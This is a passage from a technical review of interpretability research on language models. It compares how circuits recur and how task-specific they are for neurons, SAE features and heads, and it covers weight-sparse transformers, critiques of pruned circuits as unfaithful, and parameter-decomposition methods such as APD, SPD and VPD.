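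Addition gave a cleaner result because the team could check every case. They traced the circuit for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated sums with a particular last digit from the rest. They found at least one strong neuron for each of the ten digits. As a control, they ran the same search for remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found strong neurons only for 2 and 5, which divide 10, and one for 4, which was the same neuron that separated odd from even sums. The digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be chance finds among thousands of candidates.

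Nobody would have found these neurons from their automatic descriptions. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents. Another neuron identifies sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. The descriptions may be poor, or the neurons may have other roles on ordinary text. Either way, a neuron's role in one circuit does not reliably indicate what it does elsewhere.

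Arora and colleagues regard the number of neurons as the main obstacle to using such circuits. In a follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), they automated the grouping they had done by hand for Texas. Their system traces a circuit, clusters the neurons by their attribution patterns and writes a description of each cluster.

### Measuring reuse and specificity

A circuit can be highly faithful and complete on one task and still describe it poorly if its units differ from one example to the next or are needed for every task. Li and Subramani measured both problems in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters each. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions.

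For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored all the units and kept the top 10 per cent. The task circuit $S$ consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits $C_i$. Reuse is the average share of an example circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If an example circuit has 24 units and 21 of them are in $S$, that example has a reuse of 0.875.

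To measure specificity, they zero-ablated each task circuit and recorded the loss of accuracy on every task, using 200 new examples. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the circuit for task $B$ is missing. The specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

Suppose addition loses 80 percentage points when its own circuit is removed, and an average of 50 when one of the other five is removed instead. Its gap is then 30 points. A gap of zero means the task's own circuit matters no more to it than the others do on average.

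Li and Subramani used two attribution scores throughout, RelP and EAP-IG (a form of integrated gradients). The last column below shows how much more accuracy the model lost than when a random set of units was ablated, as a share of its normal accuracy.

| Units | Attribution score | Median reuse | Specificity gap | Extra loss over random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 56% |
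| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 11% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 49% |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 50% |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur across examples but are barely specific to their tasks. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but they have little in common from one example to the next. The pattern was the same under mean ablation, with gaps of 1.6 and 36.1 points for the EAP-IG circuits.

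The choice of score matters more for the larger units. Removing the circuits that RelP finds among heads and blocks does little more damage than removing random ones, so their small specificity gap is hard to interpret. The two scores also select largely different neurons for the same task, with an average overlap of only 0.16 between their circuits, even though the circuits have almost the same reuse and specificity. The choice of score therefore affects which neurons are in a circuit, but not the contrast between neurons and larger units.

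### Circuits that contain almost every MLP block

Part of the result for heads and blocks follows from how few MLP blocks there are. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the circuit for a single example has 24 units if it keeps 10 per cent of them. With EAP-IG, nearly all of these are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so reuse will be high even if the examples have little in common. The circuits for different tasks must also be nearly identical, and those for Boolean logic and IOI were exactly the same.

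This also weakens the comparison with random units in the Gemma models. Li and Subramani drew each random set from outside the circuit and tried to match the circuit's mix of heads and blocks. If a circuit contains more than 20 of the 26 blocks, too few remain outside it for a match.

The number of units explains less in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Most units in its circuits are heads, so the circuits could differ much more, yet the average specificity gap was −0.6 points. However, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks. A model without any MLP blocks probably fails at every task, so removing this circuit reveals little about whether its heads are specific to addition.

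Li and Subramani compared tasks in pairs, using only units that appeared in every example, and ablated the units that belonged to just one task of the pair. Ablating the units exclusive to addition removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive units damaged other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more. Heads and blocks were therefore rarely specific to one task in this experiment.

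High reuse is not necessarily a good sign. Li and Subramani followed one small model, OLMo-2-1B, through training and found that the same heads and blocks recurred most in the first 32 billion tokens, when the model still performed near chance on most of the tasks.

### Learned features on the same six tasks

Li and Subramani repeated the experiments on Gemma-2-2B with features from public SAEs, one for the residual stream after each layer. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, while heads and blocks had at least 91 per cent on every task. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. Features and neurons were almost equal in specificity. As a share of normal accuracy, the gap was 28.3 per cent for features, 29.7 per cent for neurons and −0.2 per cent for heads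 and blocks.

The one advantage of the feature circuits was their smaller size. Removing them did about as much damage as removing the neuron circuits. The average task circuit had 226 features or 2,242 neurons. However, the method itself tends to produce smaller feature circuits. SAE features are mostly inactive, and Li and Subramani took the top 10 per cent only among those with a nonzero score, so the circuit for a single example had about 1,100 to 3,100 features, compared with about 24,000 neurons.

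They also left each SAE's error term at its original value during the ablations. In layer 22, the features left 53 per cent of the variance on these prompts unexplained, so the ablations could not remove a large part of the activation. These results do not conflict with the finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of features, because that comparison used SAEs trained on MLP outputs and selected both kinds of unit by the same rule.

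A larger dictionary did not make the features more consistent. With four times as many features, reuse stayed about the same on IOI and the colour task and fell slightly on addition.

### The exception of indirect objects

Neuron circuits were not specific on every task. In all five models, ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on that task unchanged. The known IOI circuit relies heavily on attention heads, which neuron circuits do not include.

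The feature experiment suggests a further reason. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that appeared in at least half of Gemma-2-2B's example circuits for IOI, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. They then ablated each example's own top features, and the log-probability of the right name fell by between 12 and 20. A fall of 12 makes the name about 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared features represent the fixed wording of the prompts, while the features that select the right name vary between examples.

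This is plausible, because the names change from prompt to prompt while the wording stays the same. But an example's own circuit has more than 1,000 features, several times as many as the shared set, and some of the damage may come from deleting so many at once. A fair comparison would need to delete random sets of the same size for each example.

The exception matters for any procedure that averages over prompts before pruning. If "Anna" and "Tom" have different features, pruning that keeps only recurring units will discard the features that distinguish the two names and leave the part of the network that is the same for every answer.

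### Explaining the overlap

Li and Subramani offer several explanations for why circuits of large units overlap. One is superposition, which they describe as two tasks using different features in the same head or block. But tasks can share a block in this way without superposition. For example, Gemma-2-2B has 26 blocks with 9,216 neurons each. If every neuron had a single meaning and each task used its own 100 neurons in every block, the tasks would share all their blocks but no neurons, and deleting a block would still hurt every task.

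The neuron results fit this account fairly well. Apart from the two halves of ARC, no two tasks had neuron circuits that overlapped by more than 0.19 in any model. Yet in Gemma-2-2B, ablating another task's neurons reduced accuracy on addition, the colour task and ARC by 26 to 31 per cent. The experiment does not show whether this happened because neurons carry several features or because zeroing thousands of them does general damage.

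Another explanation is that the tasks share components that any use of language requires. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani examined the three heads on 16 prompts per task. One attended mostly to the start-of-text token, as heads commonly do when they contribute little. Another attended to the important words in each task, such as digits in addition, truth values in Boolean logic and names in IOI. The third attended to answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks. Two of the three heads thus seem to do general work, but the role of the 14 MLP blocks is unknown.

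The tasks may also share neurons, but this method would tend to miss them. Both attribution scores are zero for a neuron with the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts, even if the model depends on it heavily. A whole block almost always changes a little between the prompts, so it can still enter the circuit. When Arora and colleagues instead used scores relative to zero, they found 12 neurons that were active on every dataset and at many positions. They removed these neurons by hand because the neurons seemed to add nothing specific to any task. Deleting such neurons might harm performance on all six tasks, as deleting a shared block does.

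Noise in the attribution scores could also explain some of the low reuse among neurons. Thousands of neurons have scores close to the cut-off, so small errors can move them in or out of an example circuit. The weak agreement between EAP-IG and RelP makes this likely. But noise is a poor explanation for the specificity gap, because random errors would not make a task depend almost 30 points more on its own neurons than on those of other tasks.

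The definition of reuse magnifies the effect of noise. Suppose each example's circuit were a random 24,000 neurons from the same pool of 53,000. Each neuron would appear in about 45 per cent of the circuits, just short of the half required for inclusion in the task circuit. The task circuit would be empty and reuse would be zero, even though every example used neurons from the same 22 per cent of the network. So a reuse of 3.9 per cent does not mean that the other 96 per cent of the neurons are new each time.

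### Why a small circuit need not recur

The agreement circuit has about 200 neurons, while each example circuit in Li and Subramani's main results has about 23,000 to 35,000. Low reuse in the larger circuits could come from weakly involved neurons that the smaller circuit leaves out. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because reuse still differed greatly between tasks when Li and Subramani kept only 1 per cent of the units in each example circuit, or about 2,400 neurons in Gemma-2-2B. With EAP-IG, 763 neurons recurred in at least half of the examples of the colour task, but only 37 in at least half of those from the harder half of ARC.

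Those numbers suggest that reuse depends partly on how alike the examples are. The colour-task prompts and the agreement sentences follow templates, whereas ARC's questions cover many areas of science. A question about volcanoes and one about electric circuits may need different neurons for the same reason that two IOI prompts need different names.

The teams also combine results across examples differently. Suppose neuron A scores 10 on a fifth of the examples and zero on the rest, while neuron B scores 1 on all of them. Arora and colleagues select neurons by average score, so they would choose A, which averages 2, before B, which averages 1. Li and Subramani would leave A out of the task circuit because it appears in only 20 per cent of the example circuits. A small circuit can therefore have high average faithfulness across a task even if many of its neurons contribute nothing on any given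 example.

A small circuit also does not show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. Faithfulness on agreement depends only on what the neurons do in agreement sentences, so the neuron that responds to "it" and to Russian nouns passes that test as easily as a neuron with a single role. The specificity gap is better evidence on this point because it compares several tasks, but six tasks cover little of what a language model does.

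Both studies leave open whether the units outside a circuit are unimportant. Li and Subramani ablate the circuits themselves and random sets of units, but never everything outside a circuit, so they do not test whether their circuits could do the tasks alone. Arora and colleagues do run that test, by ablating all the discarded neurons at once. Neither study tests mechanistic faithfulness, the stricter requirement that ablating any combination of discarded units preserve the output. Suppose 10,000 discarded neurons each add 0.001 to the logit difference and another 10,000 each subtract 0.001. Each neuron's effect falls below any reasonable cut-off, and ablating all 20,000 would leave the difference unchanged. Ablating only the first group would lower it by 10, more than enough to reverse the model's choice of verb.

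## Models trained with few connections

Researchers can force most of a model's weights to be zero during training, instead of looking for better units in a finished model. This leaves less room for several concepts to share a neuron. The approach depends on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that training with few connections reduces this sharing, and the second is that pruning such a model reveals how it works. Pruning is a search, so it can find circuits that the model doesn't use even if each neuron has a single role.

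### Forcing weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and reduced the share they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network where a circuit could have a node.

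The limit on weights discourages spreading a feature across many channels (coordinates) of the residual stream. A neuron needs 100 weights to read a feature spread evenly across 100 channels, but only one to read a feature that has its own channel. The limit also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating it would turn most of the zero weights into small nonzero ones. A member of the project argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the main advantage is certainty, since the connections are sparse by construction and none exist merely because features interfere.

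In these models, a node is a single neuron, a channel of an attention head's query, key or value, or a residual channel that a block reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they learned a number $\tau_i$ for every node $i$. A node keeps its activation $x_i$ if $\tau_i$ is positive, and otherwise takes its average $\bar x_i$ over the training text:

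$$\tilde x_i = s_i x_i + (1-s_i)\,\bar x_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases}1 & \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The search minimizes the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept, $\sum_i s_i$. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The team then trimmed each circuit to the smallest size that achieved a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

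This search evaluates whole sets of nodes, so it detects when discarding a hundred small contributions makes the task fail. It found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution score did. Averaging over general text also reveals steps that are the same in both prompts of a pair, which resample ablation within the pair would miss. For example, in a task where both prompts of each pair use the same variable name, one such step copies that name.

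### How the model closes a string

In the clearest example, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. A neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron in that block is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the detector as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
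4. The head copies the positive or negative value to the last token, where it favours the matching closing mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The head's query appeared to be constant, and Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing it at one value across all training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges, of which this circuit uses nine. The other 32 connect the same parts to the rest of the network, so the labels may not cover everything these parts do. The team found that some nodes keep their meaning on all training text. One node's activation is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Other nodes are less consistent, and in the circuits for harder tasks, concepts often remain spread over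 a few nodes that also have other functions.

The team tested a prediction based on a circuit for closing nested lists. One channel marks each opening bracket, a head averages that mark over all preceding tokens, and a second head applies a threshold to the average to detect a nested list. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10 and one gives 0.05, but two in 40 tokens also give 0.05. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. The unpruned model and dense models of similar ability all made this error.

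That is better evidence than a low task loss, because it concerns the intact model on inputs that were not used in the pruning. But the bracket circuit is less tidy. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the description leaves out 59 other channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. The team also removed some redundant nodes by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

### The price in computing

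Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent this. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but a worse language model. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and was a better language model, but the team could not increase the number of nonzero weights beyond tens of millions without losing interpretability. They do not expect such models ever to match the best dense ones.

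They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations from one model to the other at each layer. Changing the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and they present both results as preliminary.

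Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid sparse training by approximating each weight matrix of a finished model as the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. They use the coordinates between $A$ and $B$ as units, each of which reads from a few channels and writes to a few. After replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and adjusting the nonzero values, they reached a loss of 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 and needed about 140 times as much text.

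### Fewer edges and fewer nodes

The main evidence that sparse training reduces sharing comes from comparing a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on general code. The sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. Ablating the sparse model's circuits severely damaged its performance, so the rest of the model could not easily do the tasks.

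Counting edges favours sparse models because only nonzero weights count as edges. Suppose 20 neurons can take input from the same 20 channels. A dense model has 400 edges between them. A model in which nine tenths of those weights are zero has only 40, but a reader still has to understand all 20 neurons and 20 channels, and each may be as polysemantic as in the dense model.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this pattern in vision transformers, which classify images. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained model, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted circuits for 100 classes of image. The circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's, roughly in line with the overall reduction. They had slightly more nodes, at 15.6 to 15.9 per cent of the total compared with 15.0 per cent in the dense model. The circuits for different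 classes did not become more distinct either. Nodes that appeared in at least 90 per cent of the circuits made up 17.7 per cent of an average circuit in the dense model and 19.7 per cent in the sparsest ones.

Zhang removed weights from a network that had already learned to compute with all of them, whereas Gao and colleagues constrained the weights during training. The vision result therefore doesn't contradict theirs, but it shows that fewer edges don't necessarily mean simpler circuits.

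The replication *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) provides the missing count of nodes. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer transformers on short stories. All three sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes than the dense model's on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and a simplified form of indirect object identification. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes, and the reduction was smaller. These results support the claim that sparse training reduces sharing, but they cover few tasks and only models with at most 1.4 million nonzero weights.

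### Describing single weights

If sparse training gives each part of a model fewer functions, a person might be able to describe the role of even a single weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on weights sampled from the MLP blocks of four models. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 simple rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

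To score a rule, they restored the deleted weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss by 10. Restoring it where the rule applies cuts that increase to 1, which recovers 0.9 of it, while restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 8, which recovers 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

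The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

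The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because those models come from Drori's work and were trained on the same stories. Part of the gap may arise because deleting a single weight from a dense model usually changes the loss so little that noise dominates the score, so a weight with a clear but small role would fail. Among sparse-model weights with larger effects, about a quarter passed. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the percentages by up to 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

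Most surviving weights in the sparse models still failed the test. Some may have roles that the rules could not express, because nearly all the rules concerned the current token or its neighbours, and none could depend on, for example, whether a string was still open. A weight that passes is only partly explained, since its rule gives the conditions under which it matters but not what it computes. Weights can still be more specific than neurons. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers in general, while its nine input weights have separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

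Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, looked for units in the same Python model that respond to particular Python constructs: 43 kinds of syntax, such as loops and import statements, and 63 built-in objects, such as `print`. The units were coordinates of the MLP outputs rather than neurons inside the blocks. For each construct, Wilam kept the coordinates that were active across many varied prompts, and found at least one for all 106 constructs under nine combinations of thresholds. This result alone shows little, because a coordinate that is active on all Python code would be kept for every construct.

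A second set of prompts contains the keyword without the construct, as when "break" appears inside a comment. At the highest activation threshold, in layer 5, the circuits for six one-line statements such as `break` and `import` contained 16 units in total. Ten of these (62.5 per cent), or fewer than two per statement, did not respond to the keyword alone. In the circuits for 34 built-in objects, all 36 units responded to the keyword alone. Wilam did not ablate any units, so the model may not use them to process the constructs. The study also had no dense model for comparison, so it cannot show that sparse training produced these units.

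### Pruned circuits that the model does not use

Drori argues mainly against the pruning, presenting several signs that the circuits it produces are not what the intact model uses. Drori does not dispute that sparse models have smaller circuits or that these circuits look interpretable.

Drori first ran the search on a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the target was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. There was no reason for the model to have learned this, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes gave the target a typical probability above 95 per cent. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size distinguishes the two tasks, but not by much.

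A search can succeed on a nonsensical task by removing only one of two contributions that cancel, which creates a preference that the intact model lacks. A network with 1,000 nodes has about $10^{57}$ sets of 30, so there are many such accidents for a good optimizer to find. Gao and colleagues defended mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That may be true of a typical set of deletions, but the search selects for sets that improve performance.

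On the real tasks, the pruned circuits also behaved differently from the intact model. In the intact model, the attention head behind the pronoun circuit attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes respond almost only to names. Pruning also changed what other nodes represented. One node detected questions in the pruned model, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish questions from statements.

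Drori also tested the circuits on new prompts. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right continuation is "him", for Leo. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's. When both names have the same gender, only the first method works. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such prompts, so it cannot have relied on the second method. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

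Normalisation explains some of this, because it scales up whatever remains after a deletion, as it does in self-repair. A node that contributed little in the intact model can then determine the answer. When Drori held the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits needed many more nodes. With this change, circuits from the larger of two models did better on same-gender prompts, but circuits from the smaller model did worse.

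All these circuits used zero ablation, which Drori adopted because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The results therefore don't directly test the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. Drori suggests that mean ablation might have been more faithful, but would have required about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite, but thought the evidence of nodes changing roles was very clear.

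Another commenter asked whether the results were just an instance of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small parts that can learn a task well. Drori replied that those parts need further training, whereas some earlier studies had solved vision tasks by masking random weights without training them. The commenter accepted the correction.

Yan and colleagues raise a related doubt using mean ablation. In their GPT-2-sized model, trained with sparse weights, removing the circuits for two of four tasks had almost no effect on the score or improved it, so the rest of the model could do those tasks. But that model kept about a third of its weights, a far larger share than Gao and colleagues' models kept. Yan and colleagues also chose nodes by attribution score instead of learning a mask.

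### Making the search harder to fool

A commenter who had seen similar failures elsewhere proposed a stricter test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversary then chooses which of the discarded nodes to ablate, leaving the others running. If $D$ is the set of discarded nodes and $L(A)$ is the loss when only the nodes in $A$ are ablated, the circuit's loss becomes

$$\max_{A \subseteq D} L(A).$$

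The usual test measures only $L(D)$. The adversary searches for the worst subset by adjusting a mask to increase the loss. It must use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, or it could exploit noise in individual prompts and make even a faithful circuit fail. Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of adversarial ablation as a training objective.

The adversary would easily expose the nonsense circuit, because it can choose to ablate nothing and the intact model does not do the task. The circuit that relies on the second name is harder to detect. On prompts with one male and one female name, both that circuit and the intact model give the right answer, so the adversary would have to find a harmful combination by ablating only some of what the circuit leaves out. Testing the circuit on same-gender prompts is simpler. The adversary might also miss that the attention pattern is absent,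 since the pronoun circuit works with uniform attention and could work equally well with the original pattern restored.

Zhang kept ordinary mean ablation in the vision study but changed the search in response to Drori's findings. Zhang required the circuits to reproduce the model's decisions instead of the correct labels, which rules out tasks the model cannot do. Zhang also stopped each normalisation step from dividing by less than it does in the intact model. Without this limit, the dense model's circuits lost much more accuracy than those of the sparsest models, which would have made the sparse models look simpler than they were.

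To check the resulting circuits, Zhang removed 70 per cent of the dense model's weights without retraining, then restored only those in one class's circuit. This reversed 93 per cent of the damage to the log-probability of the right class, summed over the classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes reversed at most 42 per cent. A learned mask can therefore find parts that a decision depends on, at least in a dense vision model. Nobody has reported the same check on a language model trained with sparse weights.

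## Parameter components as the units to keep or discard

Adversarial ablation, proposed above as a test of finished circuits, can also help researchers choose the units. In parameter decomposition, they split the network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, and train the pieces so that most can be deleted on any given input without changing the output.

When a network's weights are split into pieces, any selection of the pieces still runs in the original architecture, which is not true of a transcoder. A piece can also span several neurons, heads or layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights behind this fact may be scattered over many neurons in several layers but still form a single vector in the space of all the weights. Deleting that vector should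 change the output only when the network uses the fact.

The earlier case of three features in two neurons shows what such a split looks like. The matrix that writes the features into the neurons is a sum of three pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-\tfrac12\\0&0&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

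When only feature 2 is active, the first and third pieces multiply zeros, so deleting them changes nothing. Deleting the second piece removes feature 2 and leaves the other features intact, which cannot be done by deleting neurons. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition could not find these three pieces, because they give at most as many pieces as the rank of the matrix, which is two here.

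### Two earlier methods

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. Each parameter component in APD is a full set of weights for the whole network. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on an input and use gradients to score how much each parameter component contributes to the output.
2. Add up the $k$ highest-scoring parameter components and run the network with only those weights.
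3. Adjust the parameter components so that this second run matches the original output. Two further losses keep their sum close to the original weights and favour parameter components that have low rank and occupy few layers.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks. In the original toy model of superposition, it found one parameter component for each feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 6 to 11 per cent too short. The second was the disputed network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and APD found a parameter component for each function. Ablating half of the parameter components hardly affected the output unless that half included the components for the active inputs, in which case it did much more damage. The third network spread the same task over two layers. APD again found a parameter component for each function, with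 weights in both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

APD would be hard to apply to a language model. Storing 10,000 parameter components takes 10,000 times as much memory as storing the network. The researcher also has to choose $k$, the number of active parameter components, before knowing how many mechanisms the network uses, and the results are very sensitive to this choice. Gradient scores also introduce errors.

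*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduces SPD, which splits each weight matrix separately into small pieces called subcomponents. Instead of using gradient scores and a fixed $k$, SPD trains a predictor of which subcomponents an input needs, then ablates the rest by random amounts and checks the output. It trains with four losses. One favors subcomponents that sum to the original weights, and another favors needing few of them. The other two favor a correct output when SPD randomly ablates subcomponents, either across the whole network or one layer at a time.

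SPD recovered the features of the toy model of superposition with almost no shrinkage. It also solved two problems that APD had failed to solve. One was the same toy model with an extra matrix in the middle that copies its two-dimensional input unchanged. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents for that matrix but used only two, the fewest that can sum to it. The other was a three-layer network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons.

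In the network with 100 functions, APD and SPD disagreed about the matrix that carries the neurons' output. APD split it into about 100 parameter components, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all needed for every function, which amounts to one large parameter component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD got this wrong because of a poor choice of $k$, and SPD's account matched the neurons' contributions more closely. But they did not know the right answer for this matrix in advance, so this result is weaker evidence for SPD than its results on the features of the first toy model. SPD also split the matrix into about 100 parts when they gave too much weight to the loss that limits how many subcomponents are needed. Its results for the networks with several layers varied with the random starting point.

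### Rank-one pieces and their importance

Bushnaq and colleagues extended SPD to a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, dated April 2026. They call the new method VPD, for adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l = \Delta^l + \sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each term of the sum is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the incoming activations with $V_c^l$ and multiplies $U_c^l$ by the result. Its output always lies along $U_c^l$, so its matrix has rank one. The remainder $\Delta^l$ makes the sum exact. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so VPD can separate features that are in superposition.

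Storing a rank-one subcomponent takes much less memory than storing a full matrix. An MLP matrix in the studied model has 768 × 3,072 entries, about 2.4 million, but each of its subcomponents can be stored as 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.

For every subcomponent at every token, a separate network predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that a researcher should be able to remove any share of it. VPD tests the prediction by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

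$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is always 1. If $g_c$ is 0.2 and $r_c$ is 0.5, the mask is 0.6. The remainder always has an importance of zero. If $W'(r)$ denotes the masked weights, mechanistic faithfulness requires

$$f(x \mid W'(r)) \approx f(x \mid W) \quad \text{for every choice of } r.$$

An ordinary pruning test checks only the case where every $r_c$ is 0.

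Training minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

$$\mathcal L = \beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal L_{\text{remainder}}.$$

In the table, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $p$ is an exponent that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, and $n_c$ is the sum of $g_c^p$ over all tokens in the batch.

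| Loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | $\max_r D\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W'(r))\big)$ | The output survives the worst ablation found |
| Random | The same divergence, for random $r$ | The output survives typical ablations |
| Importance | $\sum_c g_c^p$, averaged over tokens | Each token needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency | $\sum_c g_c^p \log_2(1+n_c)$, averaged over tokens | Each subcomponent does little |
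| Remainder | Average squared entry of $\Delta$ | The subcomponents nearly add up to $W$ |

The adversary is an optimizer that adjusts $r$ to make the output as wrong as possible. SPD relied on random ablations, which seldom come close to the worst case. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, they found ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the predictions worse than random.

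The frequency loss separates unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one rank-one subcomponent, as the connections of several circuits do in the ping-pong construction. Suppose a subcomponent does two jobs, each at 400 tokens in a batch. The importance loss counts 800 uses whether or not VPD splits the subcomponent in two. The frequency loss, before averaging, is 800 × log₂(801) ≈ 7,717 for one subcomponent and 800 × log₂(401) ≈ 6,918 for two, so splitting lowers this loss.

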